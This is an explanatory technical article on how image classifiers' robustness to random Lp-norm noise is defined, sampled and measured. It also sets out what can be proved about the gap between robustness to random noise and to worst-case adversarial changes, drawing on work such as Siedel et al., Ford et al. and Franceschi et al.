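# Robustness of image classifiers to random Lp-norm corruptions: how it is defined, tested and related to adversarial robustness

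## Random noise, worst-case noise and the Lp norms

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". A network that is almost always right on clean photographs may still make mistakes when the pixels change slightly. Researchers test for such failures either by searching for the most harmful change of a given size, as an attacker would, or by adding random noise of a given size and counting the mistakes. Both tests usually measure size with an Lp norm. A random Lp corruption is noise drawn at random from all the changes whose Lp norm stays within a chosen limit.

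### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d = 3,072. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers often write small changes as fractions with denominator 255. Let x be the image, y its correct class and f(x) the class that the classifier assigns. A change δ is a list of d numbers, positive or negative, to add to x.

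The Lp norm of δ is

‖δ‖ₚ = ( Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p), where the sum runs over i = 1, …, d.

If an image has only four values and the change to it is δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the norm for p = 1 is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. For p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit p = ∞ the norm is the size of that entry, 0.4. For p below 1 the result is not strictly a norm, because the size of two changes added together can exceed the sum of their separate sizes. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, acknowledge that calling it a norm is an abuse of the term but do so anyway, as do most papers on the subject.

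The Lp ball of radius ε around x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Which changes fit inside depends heavily on p, as two changes with the same L2 norm show:

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Of the two changes, an L1 ball of radius 0.4 contains only the concentrated one, and an L∞ ball of radius 0.2 contains only the spread-out one. For the same reason, random noise drawn from an Lp ball looks different depending on p. At low p, most pixel values barely change and a few change a lot, which produces scattered specks. At p = 2, it resembles Gaussian noise, like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. At p = ∞, every pixel value shifts by its own random amount between −ε and ε.

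The formula does not work at p = 0, so L0 corruptions need a separate rule. Siedel and colleagues set a randomly chosen fraction ε of the pixel values to 0 or 1, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. For L0 corruptions, ε is therefore a fraction rather than a distance.

### Any error in the ball, or how much error

For N test images, the two kinds of robustness are

adversarial robustness = (1/N) Σ 1{ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

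noise accuracy = (1/N) Σ P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ random in the same ball,

where both sums run over the test images and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put both in terms of the error set, meaning all the points in image space that the classifier gets wrong. An image passes the adversarial test only if no part of the error set lies within its ball. Its contribution to noise accuracy is the share of the ball that the error set leaves free.

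Adversarial robustness can be far lower than noise accuracy. If the error set fills one millionth of an image's ball, the image counts as a failure for adversarial robustness and as 99.9999% correct for noise accuracy. With the same ball and test images, adversarial robustness can never exceed noise accuracy. It also can't exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the unchanged image. Noise accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, since noise occasionally moves a misclassified image into the right class.

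Noise accuracy is also easier to measure than adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing adversarial robustness exactly for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run attacks, which search for inputs the network misclassifies, mostly by following its gradients. An attack can miss mistakes that exist, so published figures for adversarial robustness are upper bounds, and a stronger attack can lower them. Estimating noise accuracy only requires drawing random noise and counting how often the network is right. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) found that one draw per image is often enough to estimate an average over a large test set. Estimating a very small failure probability for a single image is much harder.

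### What goes into the average

The probability inside the sum for noise accuracy describes one image, and it has a name of its own, probabilistic robustness:

PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y ).

Averaging PR over a test set hides how failures are distributed across images. A noise accuracy of 99% might mean that every image fails in 1% of draws, or that 1% of the images always fail. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, therefore also reports the share of images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the failure probability the user will tolerate. With ρ = 0.001, this share is 0% in the first case and 99% in the second.

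Adversarial robustness discards even more information, because an image misclassified at a single point in its Lp ball counts the same as one misclassified at half the points. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that reads medical scans, which might resist every small change on 80% of the scans but often fail under ordinary sensor noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random noise overall, even if it is worst-case robust on many fewer scans. That preference makes sense when the noise comes from the scanner, but not when someone has a motive to tamper with the images.

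A tester must also decide what counts as a failure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. The network fails if its prediction for the changed image differs from its prediction for the original, from the true class of the original, or from the true class of the changed image. These definitions agree when the network classifies the original correctly and the change doesn't alter the true class, but otherwise they can differ. A network that labels every image "cat" never changes its prediction, so it gets a perfect score under the first definition even though it is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Wang and colleagues rejected that definition for this reason and compared the prediction on the noisy image with the true class of the original, as noise accuracy does.

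The remaining choice is which images to include. Zhang and colleagues average PR only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, but compute adversarial robustness over all test images. They argue that a network deserves no credit for being "robustly wrong" about an image. With those images left out, any changed prediction is also a wrong one. However, the average then ignores errors on clean images, so PR and accuracy under noise can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose that one network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and keeps 98% of those correct under noise, while another classifies 84% correctly and keeps 99.5%. The second has the higher average PR, but it classifies only about 84% of all noisy images correctly, compared with about 93% for the first, ignoring the few that noise happens to correct.

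### When the noise changes the right answer

All of these scores compare a prediction on a changed image with the label of the original. This assumes that the noisy image has the same correct label as the clean one, as Ford and colleagues state explicitly. Adversarial benchmarks assume the same for every point in the ball, but the correct label sometimes changes within it.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The digit came from MNIST, an old test set of small grey images. They then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On digits that the team redrew by hand within that radius, the network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because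 it kept giving the original answer, as guaranteed, after the digit had become a different one.

The problem also occurs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, which is much smaller than 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked what was then the most robust network and collected the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object or showed something else. It estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they get every image right that the network did. That figure is rough because the only human subjects were three team members. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution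 Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar anecdotal evidence: a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the fooled model on two attacked images.

Random noise is much less likely to change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and showed it beside random noise of the same norm. Spread over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture at the usual input size, that noise comes to about 0.05 per value, which adds visible grain but still leaves a goldfinch. Almost no random draw will resemble a pineapple. Random noise can, however, hide the object. An L0 corruption with ε = 1 sets every value to 0 or 1 and leaves nothing of the picture, so a wrong answer there should not count against the classifier. For random tests, the assumption that the label stays correct is therefore safe at small radii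 and becomes doubtful as the noise grows.

### Customary radii, training methods and datasets

The standard limits in adversarial benchmarks for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and ε = 0.5 in L2. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that an image's true label should not change. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they used 4/255 in L∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks at the same two limits. The L∞ limit allows each of an image's 3,072 values to move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, while the L2 limit allows just over two steps per value if the change is spread evenly. Many authors treat 8/255 as the point where people begin to see the change, but Siedel and colleagues caution that an exact threshold is difficult to justify.

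Each kind of test has a corresponding way of training a network. Adversarial training searches for the change to each training image, within the ball, that most increases the network's loss (a numerical penalty for a bad answer), then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Noise training adds a fresh random draw to each training image and otherwise proceeds as normal. It takes no more compute than ordinary training, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 make each training step take about nine times as much.

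Most experiments with random Lp corruptions use small images, because training on them takes little compute. Siedel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). Zhang and colleagues used those three as well as MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CINIC-10 (a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10) and a subset of ImageNet.

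### Why two fields grew apart

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input designed to fool a model. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers stopped working with this definition because someone has to judge what each altered image shows. An Lp ball avoids this by using a formula to limit the size of the change. If every change in the ball is too small to alter what the image shows, an algorithm can search the ball for errors, or a proof can rule them out, without a human checking the results. By the late 2010s, Lp balls were the standard setting for both attacks and defences.

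In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) complained that much of the literature used "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness. They noted that speech recognition research pays more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to malicious audio, because these common problems are always present and remain unsolved. Their test sets, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C, simulate fog, blur, contrast loss, sensor noise and other realistic corruptions. Classifiers are scored on their average performance across types and severities of corruption, with no attacker involved.

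Benchmarks and standards now also separate adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks for Lp robustness using four attacks and for robustness to common corruptions using CIFAR-10-C. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a German specification from 2020, DIN SPEC 92001-2, that defines the two as separate properties. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks, while corruption robustness concerns differences between the data in development and in use.

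Random Lp corruptions combine the Lp ball from adversarial research with corruption research's practice of averaging performance over many corrupted images. For years, neither field paid them much attention. Siedel and colleagues argued that this was an oversight, because a classifier should not react to a change that people cannot see, whether an attacker or chance produced it.

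## How the noise is drawn, and how large it is

An easy way to draw uniform noise from an Lp ball in two dimensions is to pick random points in the square around the ball until one falls inside it. For the L2 ball, which is a disc, about 79% of tries succeed. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, this method would effectively never finish, because the ball fills almost none of the cube around it.

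### Ball volumes

The volume of an Lp ball of radius ε in d dimensions is

V = (2ε · Γ(1 + 1/p))^d / Γ(1 + d/p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n). Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of ℓₚⁿ-balls*, a survey of the mathematics, trace the formula back to Dirichlet. For p = ∞ the ball is a cube with volume (2ε)^d. At equal radius the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball, and the ratios of their volumes grow quickly with d:

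| d | L∞ volume ÷ L2 volume | L2 volume ÷ L1 volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 402 | 9,037 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3,072 | about 10^4,390 | about 10^4,991 |

Siedel and colleagues list the same ratios for d = 3 to 20, but their two columns appear to be swapped from d = 5 onward. In 3,072 dimensions, the discard method would need about 10^4,390 tries for each draw from the L2 ball.

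These ratios exaggerate the difference between the balls. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so in 3,072 dimensions a 1% larger radius multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion. An L2 ball needs a radius only 27 times larger to match the volume of an L∞ ball. The ratios show that values of ε can't be compared directly across norms, but they are a poor guide to how strong the noise is.

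### The sampling algorithm

Engineers who study control systems met the sampling problem before image researchers did. They wanted to know how often a controller fails when the physical quantities it depends on vary randomly within known bounds. For this purpose Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (1998), in *Uniform Sample Generation in ell_p Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, showed how to draw uniform samples from Lp balls directly, with no discarding. Siedel and colleagues use their method for every p strictly between 0 and ∞:

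1. For each of the d values, draw a random number from the gamma distribution with shape 1/p and scale 1, and take its p-th root. This gives the magnitudes.
2. Give each magnitude a random sign. Call the resulting list z.
3. Divide z by its own Lp norm, which puts it on the surface of the ball of radius 1.
4. Draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the radial factor r = w^(1/d).
5. Multiply by ε · r and add the result to the image.

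Suppose d = 4, p = 1 and ε = 0.6, and the first two steps produce z = (0.7, −0.2, −1.6, 0.5). The L1 norm of z is 3.0. If w = 0.5, then r = 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84, and the noise is z · 0.6 · 0.84 / 3.0 ≈ (0.12, −0.03, −0.27, 0.08). Its L1 norm is 0.50, so it lies inside the ball of radius 0.6.

The gamma distribution ensures that the directions are distributed correctly. After the first two steps, each entry of z has a probability density proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|ᵖ). For p = 2 this is a bell curve, and for p = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Because the entries are independent, the density of the whole list is the product of their densities, which is proportional to exp(−‖z‖ₚᵖ). This depends only on the Lp norm of z, so the method favours no part of the ball's surface over another. The radial factor then sets the distance from the centre. The points within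 a fraction r of the full radius make up a share r^d of the ball's volume, and w^(1/d) falls below r with exactly that probability. Prochno and colleagues prove that the result is uniform in the ball and that the same construction works for any symmetric convex shape.

The L∞ and L0 norms need no special sampling method. Shifting each pixel value by its own uniform random amount gives a uniform draw from the L∞ cube, and L0 noise can be drawn by following its definition, which resets a random fraction of the values.

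### Almost every draw lies at the surface

In high dimensions the radial factor hardly matters, because almost every draw lands close to the surface of the ball. The factor's median is 0.5^(1/d), which is 0.71 for d = 2 but 0.9998 for d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR image. In two dimensions, 98% of draws lie more than 1% of the radius below the surface, compared with about 4 in 100 trillion for a CIFAR image. Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in ℓₚⁿ-balls*, show that the gap between a draw and the surface, measured as a fraction of the radius and multiplied by d, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 as d grows. The average gap for a CIFAR image is therefore about 1/3,072 of the radius.

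A test that draws uniformly from a ball of radius ε thus tests robustness at distance ε and provides almost no information about weaker noise. Testing a mixture of strong and weak noise requires varying ε or changing the distribution of w. Siedel and colleagues mention the second option. They usually draw w uniformly, but not for the corruptions they chose to be imperceptible, where they wanted each image to receive the maximum change. This exception makes no practical difference for images with 3,072 values.

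Leaving out the radial factor gives noise exactly on the surface, though not always spread evenly over it. The normalised draws follow the cone measure, under which the probability of a patch of surface is the volume of the cone between the patch and the centre, divided by the volume of the ball. Prochno and colleagues note that this agrees with surface area for p = 1, 2 and ∞. For other fixed p above 1, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, so it matters little for images.

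### The Euclidean length of a draw

A radius of 25,000 in L0.5 cannot be compared directly with one of 0.01 in L∞, so the size of the noise is usually measured by its L2 norm, or Euclidean length. In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a given Lp ball have about the same Euclidean length, because the length is computed from a sum over thousands of independent entries, and such sums vary little.

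The length follows from two averages over the entries of z. The average of zᵢ² is Γ(3/p)/Γ(1/p), so the Euclidean length of z is close to √(d · Γ(3/p)/Γ(1/p)). The average of |zᵢ|ᵖ is 1/p, so the Lp norm of z is close to (d/p)^(1/p). Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by ε gives

typical ‖δ‖₂ ≈ ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) · p^(1/p) · √( Γ(3/p) / Γ(1/p) ).

For p = 2 the right-hand side is ε. For p = ∞ it is ε · √(d/3), because a value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a mean square of ε²/3. Prochno and colleagues give a limit theorem with the same typical length and a formula for the variation around it.

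Siedel and colleagues picked six noise settings for CIFAR and six for Tiny ImageNet that they judged "imperceptible" after looking at a small batch of corrupted images. They later built a score on these settings. They do not report Euclidean lengths, but the formula gives them, with d = 3,072 for CIFAR and d = 12,288 for Tiny ImageNet. The distribution of z also gives the median size of the largest change to any single value:

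| Norm | CIFAR ε | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Tiny ImageNet ε | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 25,000 | 0.40 | 0.078 | 700,000 | 1.41 |
| L1 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.068 | 125 | 1.59 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 2 | 2.00 |
| L10 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 1.83 |
| L50 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 2.27 |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The Euclidean length of the noise has a standard deviation between CIFAR draws of about 4% for L0.5 and below 1% for the other norms. The nominal CIFAR radii differ by a factor of 2.5 million, yet the lengths all lie between 0.32 and 0.64. Since the team chose the settings by eye, Euclidean length seems a reasonable rough guide to how visible random noise is. The settings still differ in strength. On CIFAR the L1 noise is twice as long as the L∞ noise, and on Tiny ImageNet the L∞ noise is less than half as long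 as any of the others. A network may therefore perform better on the L∞ setting simply because there is less noise.

None of the six settings is an L0 corruption, perhaps because resetting even a small share of an image's values changes the image much more than the L2 setting does. When a value is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean squared change ranges from 0.25 for mid-grey to 0.5 for a value already at 0 or 1. Resetting 0.5% of a CIFAR image's values therefore produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 2.0 to 2.8, four to six times that of the L2 setting.

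### How the noise spreads over the pixels

Noise of similar length can be spread very differently over an image. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the L0.5 setting for CIFAR changes half the pixel values by less than half a step, while the largest change is typically about 20 steps. In the L∞ setting, no value changes by more than about two and a half steps.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, relate values of p to familiar kinds of damage. They use p = ∞ to model the error from rounding brightness to a limited number of levels, which is roughly uniform within half a step either way. For an ordinary image file with 255 steps, that is L∞ noise with a radius of about 0.002, a fifth of the "imperceptible" setting. Noise at p = 2 is close to Gaussian noise because, as d grows, any few coordinates of a random point in an L2 ball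 approach independent Gaussians. L2 noise with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR is therefore nearly the same as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 per value.

Franceschi and colleagues call the noise at p = 1 sparse and compare it to salt-and-pepper noise. The comparison is loose, because salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values untouched, while this noise changes nearly every value a little. In the L1 setting for CIFAR, the average change is about two brightness steps, and only about 0.7% of values change by more than five times that. The noise does have more outliers than Gaussian noise.

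The L1 ball contains sparse changes, but they lie in its corners, which random draws almost never reach. In the ball of radius 25, an adversary could switch 25 values from black to white, a change with a Euclidean length of 5, about eight times that of a typical draw. The gap is smaller for L∞. At the standard adversarial limit of 8/255, a random draw has a length of 1.00, and a change that moves every value by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The size of change needed to cause an error also depends on its direction, and the proofs about random and worst-case noise start from this fact.

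### Do different balls cover the same noise?

Testing on noise from two different balls might be redundant if noise from one usually falls inside the other. Siedel and colleagues used simulation to check whether it does. They drew 1,000 samples from an Lp ball with the same dimension as a CIFAR image and counted how many lay inside an L2 ball of radius 4. They then did the same in reverse, counting how many of 1,000 samples from the L2 ball lay inside the Lp ball. They repeated both counts over a range of radii for six values of p.

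At most radii, either the L1 ball contained nearly all the samples from the L2 ball or the reverse. The L0 and L2 balls shared almost no samples over a wide range of radii. L0.5 and L∞ fell in between, with a smaller range of radii at which neither ball contained the other's samples.

The fixed lengths of the draws explain these results. Since nearly all draws from an Lp ball have the same Euclidean length, either almost all of them fit inside the L2 ball or almost none do. Kabluchko and colleagues prove a general version of this. As d grows, the share of one ball that lies inside another with a different norm tends to 0 or 1, except at one critical ratio of their sizes. For the L2 ball of radius 4 and d = 3,072, the formulas put the switches at these radii:

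| Other ball | Its draws fit inside the L2 ball when ε is below | L2 draws fit inside it when ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | about 249,000 | about 460,000 |
| L1 | about 157 | about 177 |
| L∞ | about 0.125 | about 0.27 |

The L1 and L2 balls each exclude the other's draws only when the L1 radius is between about 157 and 177, which matches the near-complete nesting in the simulation. For L∞, the corresponding range is 0.125 to 0.27. An L0 corruption of a real image falls outside the L2 ball once ε exceeds about 0.01 to 0.02, depending on how many values are close to black or white. An L2 draw changes every value, so it counts as an L0 corruption only if ε = 1.

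Siedel and colleagues concluded that testing on many different norms above zero is largely redundant, because the noise mostly comes from the same region of image space. The simulation alone is weak support for this, since noise can lie inside a ball without resembling the noise drawn from it. Draws from an L1 ball of radius 100 have a Euclidean length of about 2.6 and all lie inside the L2 ball of radius 4. But draws from that L2 ball have a length of almost exactly 4, and the chance that one is as short as 2.6 is around 1 in 10^600. The two tests therefore use noise of different strengths and share practically no points. Experiments on networks are needed to show whether classifiers nevertheless respond to both in the same way.

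### What clipping does to the radius

The sampling algorithm can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. For example, adding 0.05 to a pixel value of 0.98 gives 1.03. This is usually fixed by clipping, which replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. Here, clipping reduces the change from 0.05 to 0.02. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) points out that clipping makes the noise smaller than its nominal size whenever it alters a value.

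How much noise clipping removes depends on the image. If a value is already at 0 or 1, clipping cancels the half of random changes that would push it out of range, which halves the mean square change for that value. If a fifth of an image's values are at the limits and the noise is too weak to push the others out of range, the Euclidean length of the noise falls by about 5%. If all the values are at the limits, it falls by 29%. MNIST digits, which are mostly pure black background, are closer to the second case than most photographs are. At the same nominal ε, a classifier therefore faces weaker noise on high-contrast images than on grey ones. The L∞ norm of the noise doesn't show this difference because it measures only the largest change, and a few unclipped values are enough to keep that near ε. Clipping doesn't affect L0 corruptions because they only set values to 0 or 1.

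Clipping also changes the average brightness. L∞ noise can only darken a white area, by ε/4 on average, and can only brighten a black one, so it slightly reduces the picture's contrast as well as adding grain.

Rauber and Bethge restore the intended size by scaling the noise up before clipping. The difficulty is that stronger noise causes more clipping, so the right scale η has to satisfy

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ₚ = ε.

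Foolbox, a software library for attacking networks, originally found η by binary search. Rauber and Bethge's exact solution works for any finite p of at least 1. As η grows, each pixel value's contribution to the p-th power of the norm grows in proportion to ηᵖ until the value reaches 0 or 1, and then stays fixed. The total is therefore piecewise linear in ηᵖ. Sorting the points at which values reach their limits shows which piece contains εᵖ, and a single division then gives η.

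For example, an image has only two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), and the noise is δ = (0.3, 0.4), which has a Euclidean length of 0.5. Clipping to [0, 1] reduces the change to (0.1, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.41. Scaling the noise by η ≈ 1.22 before clipping gives a change of (0.1, 0.49) and restores the length to 0.5. The first value is already clipped at 1, so the scaling increases only the change in the second.

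Whether to correct for clipping depends on the purpose of the test. Rauber and Bethge had in mind attacks that should use their full noise budget and human vision experiments that need noise of a controlled size. Someone testing a classifier for use with a camera may prefer plain clipping, because the sensor also has a maximum brightness it can record.

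## What can be proved about random and worst-case noise

Random noise usually has to be many times larger than the worst-case change before it causes errors. This is easiest to explain for a linear classifier, where the failure rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error determine each other. Most proofs for neural networks extend this case or use it as a limit.

### A flat decision boundary

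A linear classifier with two classes computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b, and chooses a class by its sign. Here w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which the sum equals zero, and the Euclidean distance from an image to this surface is

D = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

An adversary who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change of length D. Random noise rarely points that way. Suppose that noise of Euclidean length L spreads evenly over the pixel values, with independent random signs, so that each entry has a mean square of L²/d. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by Σ uᵢδᵢ, where u is the direction of the shortest path. The squares of the uᵢ add up to 1, so this sum also has a mean square of L²/d, and its typical size is only L/√d. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect.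 If many pixels carry weight, the sum roughly follows a bell curve, which gives

failure rate ≈ Φ(−D·√d / L),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Solving for L gives D·√d / |Φ⁻¹(ρ)| as the noise length that produces a failure rate of ρ. For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55, so noise must be about 24 times as long as the worst-case change to cause errors 1% of the time. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that this ratio grows in proportion to √d for linear classifiers.

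They also showed that a perfectly accurate classifier can have errors very close to the pictures it classifies correctly. Their example uses square pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by the same amount in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can sort the pictures perfectly by total brightness, but D is only √d·a. For pictures of 55 by 55 pixels and a = 0.001, an adversary can cause an error with a change of length 0.055, while random noise must have a length of about 1.3 to cause a 1% error rate.

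For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value, the typical length is σ√d and the failure rate is exactly Φ(−D/σ). Ford and colleagues consider a linear classifier that makes 1% errors at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is at distance D = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the typical noise length is about 0.17, less than this distance. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance.

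Lowering the noise error rate moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance.

### The gap in other norms

For other values of p, the comparison is between two Lp radii. Let r* be the smallest radius at which some change in the ball causes an error, and r(ρ) the smallest radius at which uniform noise from the ball causes errors with probability ρ. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, every p from 1 to ∞ and small enough ρ,

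The ratio r(ρ) / r* lies between C₁(ρ) · F and C₂(ρ) · F, where F = d^(1/p) · ‖w‖ₚ′ / ‖w‖₂ and 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on ρ but not on the image, the weights or d.

The factor F is the largest change an adversary can make to the weighted sum, divided by the typical change from random noise with the same radius ε. The adversary can change the sum by up to ε·‖w‖ₚ′. For p = ∞, it does this by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. For p = 1, it changes only the pixel value with the largest absolute weight, by ε. Random noise typically changes the sum by about ε·‖w‖₂ / d^(1/p), which follows from the length formula for random draws.

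The size of F depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. For a CIFAR image, the formula gives:

| Norm | Random weights | Equal weights | Only one pixel value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 222 | 55 | 3,072 |
| L2 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| L∞ | about 44 | 55 | 1 |

Franceschi and colleagues prove that if w points in a random direction, F approaches a constant times √d for every p above 1. The constant is 1 for p = 2 and about 0.80 for p = ∞. At p = 1, F grows like √(2d·ln d), because the largest of d random weights grows slowly with d and an L1 adversary can concentrate its perturbation on that weight.

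A classifier that reads a single pixel value is a counterexample to a universal √d rule. Under L∞ noise, the other values don't matter, and the noise on that one value is uniform between −ε and ε. A radius only 2% larger than the worst-case distance therefore already causes a 1% error rate. The bell-curve formula fails here because there is nothing to average over. The theorem still holds because its proof uses bounds on the average second and fourth powers of the weighted sum, not a bell curve.

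### Boundaries that are only roughly flat

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Franceschi and colleagues introduced a condition called "locally approximately flat". It uses the plane that touches the boundary at the point nearest to the image. Inside an Lp ball of radius η around the image, the boundary must stay between two planes parallel to this one, at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times its distance from the image. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold with the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ, the upper bound multiplied by 1 + γ, and w replaced by the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

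The assumption that the boundary is locally flat is stronger than it sounds. The ball has to contain the noise that causes the errors, so the boundary must stay nearly flat out to roughly √d times the distance to the nearest error. The result still holds if this is true for most random directions rather than all of them, which is more plausible.

In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear classifier that separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of p, they searched for the smallest radius at which 1.5% of random draws changed the prediction. They compared this radius with an estimate based on the worst-case distance and the formula for random weights, after fitting one constant (0.72) to the data. They used the same constant for VGG-19, an ImageNet network from 2014, on 200 images. The estimates were close to the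 measured radii for both classifiers.

The constant carried over from MNIST to VGG-19, whose input has almost 200 times as many values, which is good evidence for the √d rule. The constant's value is less well supported. For p = 2, the fitted estimate is 0.51·√d times the worst-case distance, close to the 0.46·√d from the bell-curve formula. For p = ∞, the fitted estimate is 0.41·√d, while the bell-curve formula with random weights gives 0.64·√d.

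Rounding brightness to fewer levels acts like L∞ noise, so the theory can estimate how many levels a network needs to keep an image's label. This allowed a more practical test of the theory. The estimate was a good approximation for VGG-19 on 8,000 ImageNet images, most of which kept their label with only 3 bits, or eight levels. According to the fitted formula, an image can keep its label at 3 bits even if an adversary could change the label by moving every value by a tenth of one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

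The theory was less accurate when the noise depended on the image. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet images and measured the noise length that changed 15% of predictions. They expected this length to be between half and twice √d times the worst-case distance. It roughly was, but images with many white pixels could tolerate more noise than expected. They attribute this to white pixels often belonging to the background, so that the direction of the decision boundary is not random with respect to them.

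### Noise that is partly adversarial

An adversary may control only part of the noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, modelled this by picking m random directions and letting the adversary combine them freely. For a linear classifier, the shortest change that causes an error then has a length of about

√(d/m) · D.

On average, the m directions capture a share m/d of the squared length of the shortest path to the boundary. The adversary needs a change of length D with full control (m = d), and one of order √d·D when restricted to a random line (m = 1). An adversary who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as D, compared with several hundred times for random noise on an ImageNet picture.

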